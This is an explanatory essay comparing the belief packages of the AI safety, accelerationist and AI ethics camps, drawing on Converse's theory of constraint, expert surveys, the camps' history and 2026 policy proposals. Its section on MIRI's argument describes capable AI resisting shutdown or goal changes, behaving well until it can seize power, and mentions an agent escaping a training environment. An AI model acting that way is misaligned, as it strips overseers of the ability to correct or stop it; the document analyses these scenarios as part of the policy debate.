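# Ideological packages of the AI safety, accelerationist and AI ethics camps

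## What a belief package is, and where the three camps came from

People who argue about AI professionally fall roughly into three camps. The AI safety camp worries most about a catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction. Accelerationists hold that faster development is good and that restraint is the greater danger. The AI ethics camp gives priority to the harm AI does now and the power it gives to the companies and states that use it. Members of a camp tend to agree on many separate questions. A belief package is a set of positions that the same people tend to hold together.

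A small survey shows what a belief package looks like. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 machine-learning academics, engineers and safety researchers when, if ever, people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that beats the best human scientists at research in science and engineering. Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted AGI soon gave "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average of 3.4, while those who wanted it never built gave it 1.8.

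Neither answer follows from the other. Whether an off switch would work is an engineering question, while the AGI question is about what respondents want. Someone could trust the switch completely and still want AGI never built, because of what it would do to jobs or because of who would own it. Someone could also doubt the switch and want AGI soon anyway, and the person best known for warning that AI could cause extinction once held a similar view. Yet in this sample, one answer predicted the other fairly well. Other beliefs were not part of the package. For example, respondents' views on whether some AIs might deserve moral concern for their own sake had little to do with their other answers. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited replied, so the averages illustrate a pattern but can't establish how large it is.

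### Converse's candidates and voters

The standard way of thinking about such bundles comes from Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), Converse called what ties a person's attitudes together "constraint", and defined it as how well an observer who knows one of those attitudes can guess the others. In his example, anyone who followed politics would guess that an American who opposed expanding Social Security was a conservative who also opposed federal aid to schools, nationalised industry and a steeply progressive income tax. Converse doubted that the guess would be as accurate for an ordinary voter as for a politician.

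Converse tested this doubt on candidates for the US Congress in 1958 and a cross-section of that year's national electorate. Both groups answered questions on four domestic issues (employment, federal aid to education, federal housing and fair employment practices) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military aid and isolationism). For each pair of issues, he calculated a coefficient that is 0 when positions on the two are unrelated and approaches 1 or −1 as the relationship strengthens. He then averaged the coefficients, ignoring their signs.

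| Pairs of positions | Congressional candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The public's strongest links between issues, at 0.23, were weaker than the candidates' links between domestic and foreign policy, which were themselves somewhat weak. Across all 21 pairs of issues, the average was about 0.34 for the candidates and 0.16 for the public.

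For some pairs of issues, the gap between candidates and the public was wider than the averages suggest. The association between support for aid to education and support for federal housing was 0.61 among candidates and 0.12 among the public. Candidates who favoured aid to education also tended to be internationalists (0.35), but among the public the association was weakly negative (−0.17). A commentator who assumed that voters shared the politicians' pattern would have been less accurate than one who assumed no pattern.

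The public sample included graduates and party activists in proportion to their numbers, so the candidates were not compared only with uninformed people. The two groups answered similar but not identical questions, which weakens the comparison. For example, the public answered a question about keeping American soldiers abroad, while the candidates answered one about military aid. Later scholars have also disagreed about how much of the public's low scores came from loose beliefs and how much from poor survey questions.

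One of Converse's respondents illustrates low constraint. The man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man and he was one. Yet when asked, he felt strongly that Washington should leave electric power and housing to private business. Nobody had told him what Socialists were supposed to think about these questions, and Converse expected that he would have answered differently if someone had. Converse did not think him stupid or insincere.

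### Where constraint comes from

Converse named three sources of constraint: logic, psychology and society. He thought logic the weakest and society the strongest.

Logic constrains some positions, since nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, collect less and improve its balance. But a contradiction troubles people only when they think of both halves together, and Americans who wanted more welfare services also tended to be the most insistent on lower taxes. Converse cites an experiment in which a researcher named McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students, without mentioning that they were connected. Merely bringing the ideas to mind made the students' answers more consistent when they filled in the questionnaire again a week later. People who think about a subject every day should therefore hold fewer contradictions about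 it than people who seldom do.

Psychological constraint comes from broad premises, which Converse called "crowning postures". His example is the social Darwinist's belief in the survival of the fittest, which holds together many narrower opinions. These opinions seem to the believer to follow logically from the premise, but comparison with other believers suggests that they don't have to. The Shakers dressed plainly and withdrew from the world like the Amish, who shun machines, but the Shakers prized labour-saving devices and built a forerunner of the washing machine. In Field's survey, the premise that AI is a tool may hold opinions together in a similar way. Respondents who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown.

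Part of the social source is that people in the same position share interests and information, and so arrive at similar views. The other part is that very few people build a system of beliefs. Everyone else receives one ready-made, in what Converse called "packages", and comes to see its contents as a natural whole. People learn which beliefs go together more easily than they learn why. Converse supposed that most Americans of his day had absorbed the idea that Communists were atheists, but that few could have explained the connection. Packages learned from others can also be rearranged. The American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of the small-town right by the 1960s, but some eighty years earlier it had worked with the urban left, and its members had justified that alliance just as well.

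A correlation between beliefs cannot show which source produced it. Field's respondents may have reasoned from the nature of AI to the off switch and then to the wisdom of building AGI, or they may have picked up all three opinions from the same colleagues. One test is to change one belief and see whether related beliefs change too, which Converse called constraint in the dynamic sense. Coppock and Green (2022) found that opinions in an elite sample fitted together at any given moment but lacked this dynamic link. They tentatively suggest a social explanation, that others may be more likely to criticise elites for inconsistent positions.

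### The arithmetic of constraint

Constraint is easy to compute from the correlations between survey answers. A survey with six questions, one per issue, has fifteen pairs of questions. Each pair has a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. Respondents do not have to explain their politics. Rapoport (1978), discussing Converse, observes that correlations could reveal an organising idea that respondents have never put into words.

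If the questions are yes-or-no and opinion on each splits evenly, an observer who knows a person's answer to one question can guess their answer to another correctly with probability (1 + *r*)/2. That is 75% when *r* is 0.5, 57.5% when *r* is 0.15, and 50% when *r* is zero.

Fifteen correlations are hard to take in at once, so researchers often summarize them with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of the variation between respondents as possible. If it captures a great deal, most of the disagreement runs along a single dimension that accounts for positions on several issues.

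The calculation is short when every pair has the same correlation *r*, at or above zero. Rescale each answer so that its variance is 1, which makes the total variance 6. No question is special, so the best sum weights all six equally. The variance of a plain sum is the six variances plus two terms of size *r* for each of the fifteen pairs, or 6 + 30*r*. The technique requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which divides that figure by six and leaves 1 + 5*r*. As a share of the total, the first component therefore explains

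(1 + 5*r*) / 6

of the variance. At *r* = 0.5 this gives 58%, at *r* = 0.15 it gives 29%, and at *r* = 0 it gives 17%.

Even if the six answers were unrelated, the first component would explain at least 17% of the variance, because each answer contributes a sixth of the total. In a real sample, chance pushes the figure somewhat higher. A first component of 29% therefore suggests less of an ideology than it may seem to, since it is only 12 points above the 17% minimum.

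The first component alone also cannot show how many lines of disagreement there are. Suppose that six issues form two separate packages of three, with correlations of 0.5 within each package and none between them. The average correlation is then 0.2, and the first component explains 33% of the variance. It also explains 33% if the six issues form one loose package in which every pair correlates at 0.2. The second component distinguishes the two cases, because it explains another 33% when there are two packages but only 13% when there is one.

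Converse's coefficients are a different kind from *r*, so they can't be put directly into the formula, but he drew the same lesson. He wrote that the candidates' answers suited factor analysis, a close relative of this technique, but that the public's answers were the kind textbooks warn against using it on, because a glance showed there was almost nothing to find.

Flanders and Nungsari (2026) cite his argument in *Conditional Values*, a study of 40,960 people in 24 countries, and reason that the public's views on AI need not yet form one ideological package. They analyse only one question about AI, whether it is good or bad for humanity, so their study can show which other values correlate with a favourable view of AI, but not whether opinions on different AI issues correlate with each other.

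### Six issues

Six issues recur in the arguments between the camps.

Risk level is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, especially an existential one, which would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Timelines are forecasts of when AGI or a similar level of ability will arrive, not wishes, so a person can expect AGI in three years and dread it. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and deception, and people disagree about how much attention they deserve compared with future dangers. The dispute over regulation is about how much governments should restrict AI developers by law. In the United States it is also about preemption, a federal rule that would block or override the states' own AI laws. A developer releases open weights when it publishes a model's trained parameters, which lets anyone run and modify the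 model and cannot be undone. The debate over competition with China is largely about export controls, the limits governments set on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad.

A view on one of these issues rarely implies a view on another. Someone who is certain that AGI will never arrive cannot consistently expect it to wipe out humanity. But a person who expects AGI next year may think it will be harmless, and believing that face-recognition software fails on dark-skinned faces does not settle whether American firms should sell chips to China. If views on all six issues are nonetheless correlated, something besides logic is causing it, and the history of the camps suggests some possible causes.

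### From the Extropians to e/acc

In the mid-1990s, a group called the Extropians ran a mailing list about the future. They were transhumanists, who hoped technology would free people from ageing and other biological limits. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins its history of today's camps with this list. (Justen works at a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety work.) The list's members included Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Another member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, has since done more than anyone to spread the belief that AI may kill everyone.

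In a passage from about 1998 that Justen quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that, until further notice, the purpose of life was to get to the Singularity "as fast as possible". The Singularity, an idea he took from the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the moment when minds greater than ours arrive and humans can no longer predict the future.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the list that September, Yudkowsky (1998) had already accepted that superior minds might take humanity apart for its atoms because that was efficient. He added that his commitment to the Singularity stayed much the same whether he put the odds of his darker possibilities at zero or at 90%, and he still called it "the only sane way to go". He took extinction seriously and wanted full speed anyway, two positions that different camps hold today.

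Yudkowsky organised on that basis for a while. *The Singularitarian Principles* (1999) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. He also proposed an institution for this purpose, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. He changed his mind in stages. By 2001 he was working on how to design a "friendly" AI, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences, he dates the final break with his earlier view to late 2002. At that point he looked back at his careful arguments for going "forward at full speed" and saw that the risk he had meant to tolerate would have killed him.

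The AI safety camp and the accelerationists share an origin, and some accelerationists say so. A veteran of the Extropian list writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that the new movement is about everything the list used to discuss, from mind uploading to the settlement of space. The ties were also financial. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, to the investor Peter Thiel, who made the first big investment in their company within weeks. Hagey (2025) tells that story at length in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*.

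Two networks then turned Yudkowsky's alarm into a camp. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a forum on clear thinking that he founded in 2009, where people took AGI seriously well before most of the field did. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, first focused on global poverty. As some of their leading thinkers gave more weight to people not yet born, they moved towards threats that could prevent those people from existing. Their richest institution, Open Philanthropy, was sceptical about AI at first, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. Four years later Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI an official focus of its grants, and by Justen's count it has since given more than $530 million to the cause.

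The AI ethics camp has separate origins, which did not depend on any view about the Singularity. It emerged in the mid-2010s from research at universities and AI companies on fairness and bias in software already in use. Justen highlights findings of racial bias in face recognition and in tools that inform prison sentences. Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until her disputed dismissal in 2020, became a leading figure, along with Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini. The field gained a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and a research centre, the AI Now Institute. It also influenced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in 2022.

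According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on the site in May 2022, to some bafflement. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out a philosophy based on thermodynamics. It argues that life arose as matter arranged itself to draw energy from its surroundings, and that civilisation should carry this process further.

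Physics supplied a crowning posture of the kind Converse described, but by Jezos's account the group formed socially. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation, he recalls a few men who hung out talking about the meaning of life and then started "ripping on EAs and AI safety". "We bonded over that," he says. The group's name is a play on effective altruism. A group that forms by mocking another can decide what to think about any new question by opposing that other group, regardless of what thermodynamics may imply.

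The boundaries between the three camps are blurred. Justen warns that opinions vary widely within each camp and that a person's camp is not enough to establish what that person believes. Other observers count more camps or fewer, and many people who work on AI belong to none. Justen leaves out most academic computer scientists, who share no creed about AI's future. Also left out are the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity and who have readers but have not formed a movement. A researcher who looks for packages only among declared members of the camps misses such people and selects partly for consistency, and so will find more constraint among beliefs than exists among AI professionals at large.

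## The AI safety package

Yudkowsky first proposed his institute to hasten superhuman AI. The institute, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now wants governments to forbid such AI. *The Problem*, MIRI's February 2025 introduction for newcomers, presents the safety camp's argument in its starkest form. That autumn, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others in the camp think disaster is less likely, but they start from much the same reasoning.

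### From superhuman ability to binding limits

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop improving at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, started with no knowledge of human games and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. In early 2025, MIRI did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be "moderately surprised" if such AI took two decades to arrive.

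Progress since then has favoured this part of the argument. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions that AI has solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is only one field, but it has become harder to argue that AI will stop improving just short of the best human scientists.

MIRI next argues that very capable AI will pursue its goals stubbornly, because nobody can finish a long, difficult task in an unpredictable world without working around obstacles. Stockfish, the top chess program, shows this kind of persistence. It traps an opponent's pieces because that wins games, not because it hates the opponent. An AI trying to move a ball up a hill would treat a person in its path like a wall. It would also treat attempts to switch it off or change its goal as obstacles, since either would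 leave the ball at the bottom.

Such persistence is welcome if the AI has the right goals, but MIRI thinks developers can neither reliably set those goals nor check them. Developers train a network by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its inner workings line by line, and good behaviour can come from many different goals. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced a species that likes sugar and invented junk food. Testing an AI's behaviour does not solve the problem, because an AI that wanted power would have reason to behave well until it could take it.

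Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence for this step is indirect. MIRI grants that training is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both settle on the first simple solution that works. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has objected that such pessimism rests on an unstated assumption that an AI will fix on one narrow goal to the exclusion of everything else. In *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter replies that the pessimists had carefully argued for that conclusion rather than assuming it. Much of the disagreement within the camp is about this point.

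Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. MIRI thinks this method fails once an AI is able to take over, because people may not survive to correct the mistake. It pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two centuries of work a week. It would want the energy and materials that people live on, and might give people no more thought than builders give the crabgrass on a construction site. Less pessimistic scientists also worry that the damage could be irreversible. *Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, warns that without enough caution "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems".

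The first clear proof of danger might therefore be a disaster, so MIRI wants limits in place beforehand. It calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence until researchers know how to give it safe goals. As a first step, governments would create an "off switch" for advanced AI development. They would find out who owns the necessary chips, confine the work to a few monitored sites, and decide in advance who can order a shutdown.

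MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon. Estimates elsewhere in the camp are often far lower, partly because people can accept every step of the argument but disagree about how likely each one is, and those differences compound. Suppose disaster requires that AI surpass people soon, that it have the wrong goals, and that it then succeed in destroying humanity. If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the overall chance is the three multiplied together. Putting each at 97% gives 91%. Putting each at 80% gives 51%, close to the "more than 50%" that Hinton gave in April 2024. Putting each at 46% gives 10%, which Hinton has also called a reasonable number for the next twenty years.

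### Which positions follow

Confidence in each step of the argument leads directly to a high estimate of existential risk. The camp's other positions depend on the argument to varying degrees.

The argument requires only that superhuman AI arrive before anyone can control its goals, not that it arrive soon. MIRI thinks learning to control them could take several generations of researchers, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 could accept the whole argument. But an early date makes the conclusion urgent, and people on both sides of the camp's main internal dispute expect one. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast, in an interview titled *We are near the end of the exponential*, that "a country of geniuses in a data center" was only a few years away.

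A person can believe that AI is dangerous without supporting regulation, as Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for the Singularity shows. To support binding limits, they must also value survival above the benefits of faster progress, and believe that governments can enforce the limits and that researchers would use the extra time well. MIRI itself doubts that a well-funded crash programme would recognise a working solution, which is one reason it asks for a very long delay.

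The extinction argument implies nothing about present harms. Someone convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone may consider biased software a grave injustice or a minor nuisance. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two concerns by arguing that the social and political damage AI already does can make other existential risks worse. Anyone who accepts this has a long-term reason to fight present harms. MIRI makes a weaker connection, suggesting that people who doubt the extinction argument might still support an off switch as protection against smaller accidents, such as bots flooding the internet with misinformation during a health emergency.

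The two concerns can lead to very different positions on federal preemption of state AI laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence, insists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that states must stay free to regulate the most advanced AI, but he sees room for federal law to override them on content labels, deepfakes and child safety. Someone whose first concern was present harms might well reverse those priorities. The extinction argument alone also cannot settle questions about open weights and competition with China.

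### Stopping, or building carefully

Anthropic is the clearest case of the camp's internal split. It builds some of the most capable AI in the world, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that building it carefully reduces the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers change the odds of a bad outcome by how they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

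Amodei calls his strategy for spreading those choices a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. When a recruit joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

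Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He believes that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate", which would make this a bad trade. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. Amodei's evidence about recruits shows that rivals copy some of Anthropic's practices, but it can't show whether the copying outweighs the acceleration.

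Amodei gives three reasons against stopping altogether: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". MIRI accepts that AI could bring benefits if researchers learned to control it, but denies that it matters who builds it. MIRI believes a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, including its makers, whichever country they came from.

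In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

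Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more powerful successors. At the extreme, each model would build the next with no human involved. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it. He wants a law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

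The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, welcomed these steps but thought them far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic keeping to the 14-day wait throughout AI's rapid rise would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The model behind these figures has wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. Six weeks can still put a company at a disadvantage when its rivals are close behind, even if it gives the world very little time.

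Lifland and Amodei would each build AI under some conditions and stop under others. Their main disagreement is about how much time safety requires. If a few extra months are enough, the United States can slow down on its own and keep its lead over China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing.

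Both men nevertheless want binding law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five principles of Amodei's proposed legislation as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators are independent inspectors with roughly the access of an employee. Lifland supports the assessments, the testing and the evaluators outright, and would go further on the speed limit. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal bill should set a minimum that states can exceed. Judging by these three, belonging to the safety camp predicts someone's views on regulation better than their views on whether anyone should be building advanced AI now.

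Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published their own proposal. Whether Altman belongs to the safety camp is debatable, but he has long made some of its arguments. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, quotes him calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also that its makers should limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

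AI companies would agree on those limits together. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but before crossing each threshold a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A person could therefore reject MIRI's claim about wrong goals and still want limits on AI's abilities.

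OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The score doesn't measure a model's goals, so the required safeguards are the more important half of the plan. OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

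Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI reports that it stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, after an agent escaped a training environment. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and if the extinction argument is right, limits need to bind companies even when they would rather ignore them.

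### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often accuse the safety camp of drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru of the AI ethics camp has made this accusation, and so did Nick Clegg when he was Meta's president of global affairs, though the two have little else in common. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct the accusation as a formal argument and reject it. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 campaigned for a six-month pause in AI development.

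In their version, the first premise is that talk about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps AI companies keep discussion on the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. The argument concludes that talk about existential risk distracts from present harms.

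Swoboda and colleagues dispute both premises. Investment in generative AI soared, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction. Executives influenced policy long before anyone discussed superintelligence, and industries such as tobacco used their influence to play risks down. As for legislation, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024 and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. They argue that the second premise fails if attention is not a fixed quantity, because worry about one kind of risk can spread to another. They concede some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

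The California bills show that politicians could still act on present harms while others talked about extinction, but not how much more the politicians would have done without that talk. An experiment can test the effect of such talk, at least on individual opinions.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how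 large their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk raised belief in AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. There was no sign that they distracted readers from immediate harms, since belief that AI could cause such harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. It rose in the third experiment too, but that effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

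One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third experiment repeated the question with a larger sample and found a small rise, indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential catastrophe.

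These experiments test only part of the charge. Participants read a few headlines once and could rate every risk as serious, whereas a legislature with limited time has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, takes the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Many critics care most about these institutional effects. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper by a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, complains that long-term risk receives "outsized resources" because it suits Silicon Valley's ambitions. The sums are large, as Open Philanthropy's grants show. To prove distraction, however, a critic would have to show that some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present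 harms, and effective altruists might have spent it on pandemics or malaria instead.

A common reply is that society can worry about both short-term and long-term risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responds to a *Nature* editorial by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. This is reasonable if there is enough time and money for both. If there isn't, the right choice depends on how likely catastrophe is. Someone convinced by MIRI's argument will accept a little less attention to biased software for the sake of survival, while people who reject the argument will consider any attention diverted from that problem wasted.

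## The accelerationist package

Accelerationists think that AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that slowing it down would kill people by postponing cures and wealth. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, made this case in *Why AI Will Save the World* and, more sweepingly, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, both published in 2023.

### What delay costs

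Andreessen's manifesto lists only three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth forever, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He values AI above other technologies because it adds to intelligence, which he credits with raising living standards some ten-thousandfold in 4,000 years. Conventional estimates of world income per person put the rise at well under a hundredfold, though they account poorly for new goods such as antibiotics. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to others.

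If AI will do this much good, delaying it harms the people it would have helped. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," Andreessen writes, and he calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. He cites nuclear power as a precedent, arguing that the precautionary principle stopped the spread of reactors. Under that principle, governments should restrain a technology until its makers can show that it is safe. The harm from delay is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an undiscovered drug would have saved.

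This argument depends heavily on the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points.

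Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could easily believe that a year of safety research would reduce it enough to justify the delay. Someone who puts it at one in a million could not, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and if it included them, a far smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. The claim that people will die if AI is delayed is therefore a good argument for speed only if the risk of extinction is tiny.

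### Is the danger real?

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This does not answer MIRI's argument, which does not depend on AI having anything like an animal's desires, just as the chess engine Stockfish can trap its opponent's pieces without being alive.

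His other objection is stronger. He asks what testable hypothesis the pessimists have, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. MIRI does say the first clear proof might be the disaster itself. A government takes a serious risk of its own if it restricts a valuable technology based on a prediction that nobody can check in time.

The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, doubts that AI will kill everyone but finds the essay inconsistent. Andreessen describes AI as a program like any other, then promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely compassionate", then treats AI as mere code again when he discusses danger. Andreessen could reply that he means only that the tutor will act compassionately, but by the same reasoning an AI could act dangerously without wanting to.

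Andreessen does acknowledge one risk, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He points out that hacking, theft and terrorism are already crimes, and wants defenders to use AI against attackers. He thinks banning AI would be hopeless, because AI is built from mathematics and code that anyone can learn, and enforcing a ban would take a world government that watched every computer.

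Andreessen treats most other concerns about present harms as mistakes about economics or as threats to free speech. He argues that people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work to share between people and machines. In his view, when machines make goods cheaper, customers have money left to spend on other things, and new industries hire people to make them. He also rejects the concern that AI will increase inequality, arguing that a company that owns a valuable technology earns most by selling it to everyone. He thinks housing, education and health care drive inequality because regulation keeps new technology out of them.

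Algorithmic bias gets much less attention. Andreessen groups it with hate speech as a concern that activists carried over from their campaigns to restrict social media, and he warns readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". That may be a fair complaint about rules on what chatbots can say, but it doesn't apply to software that misidentifies dark-skinned faces or misjudges which prisoners will reoffend, because correcting those errors doesn't require censorship.

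The manifesto goes further and treats the other two camps as one opponent. It lists "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "sustainability" among the names for a single demoralisation campaign that has supposedly lasted sixty years. A reader who accepts the list can reject worries about extinction and bias together, without considering either.

### Who would write the rules

Even someone who thinks AI is dangerous might doubt that regulation would help. Andreessen borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers made fortunes once it was illegal. In his version, the Baptists are people who truly fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if burdensome rules kept out start-ups and free software.

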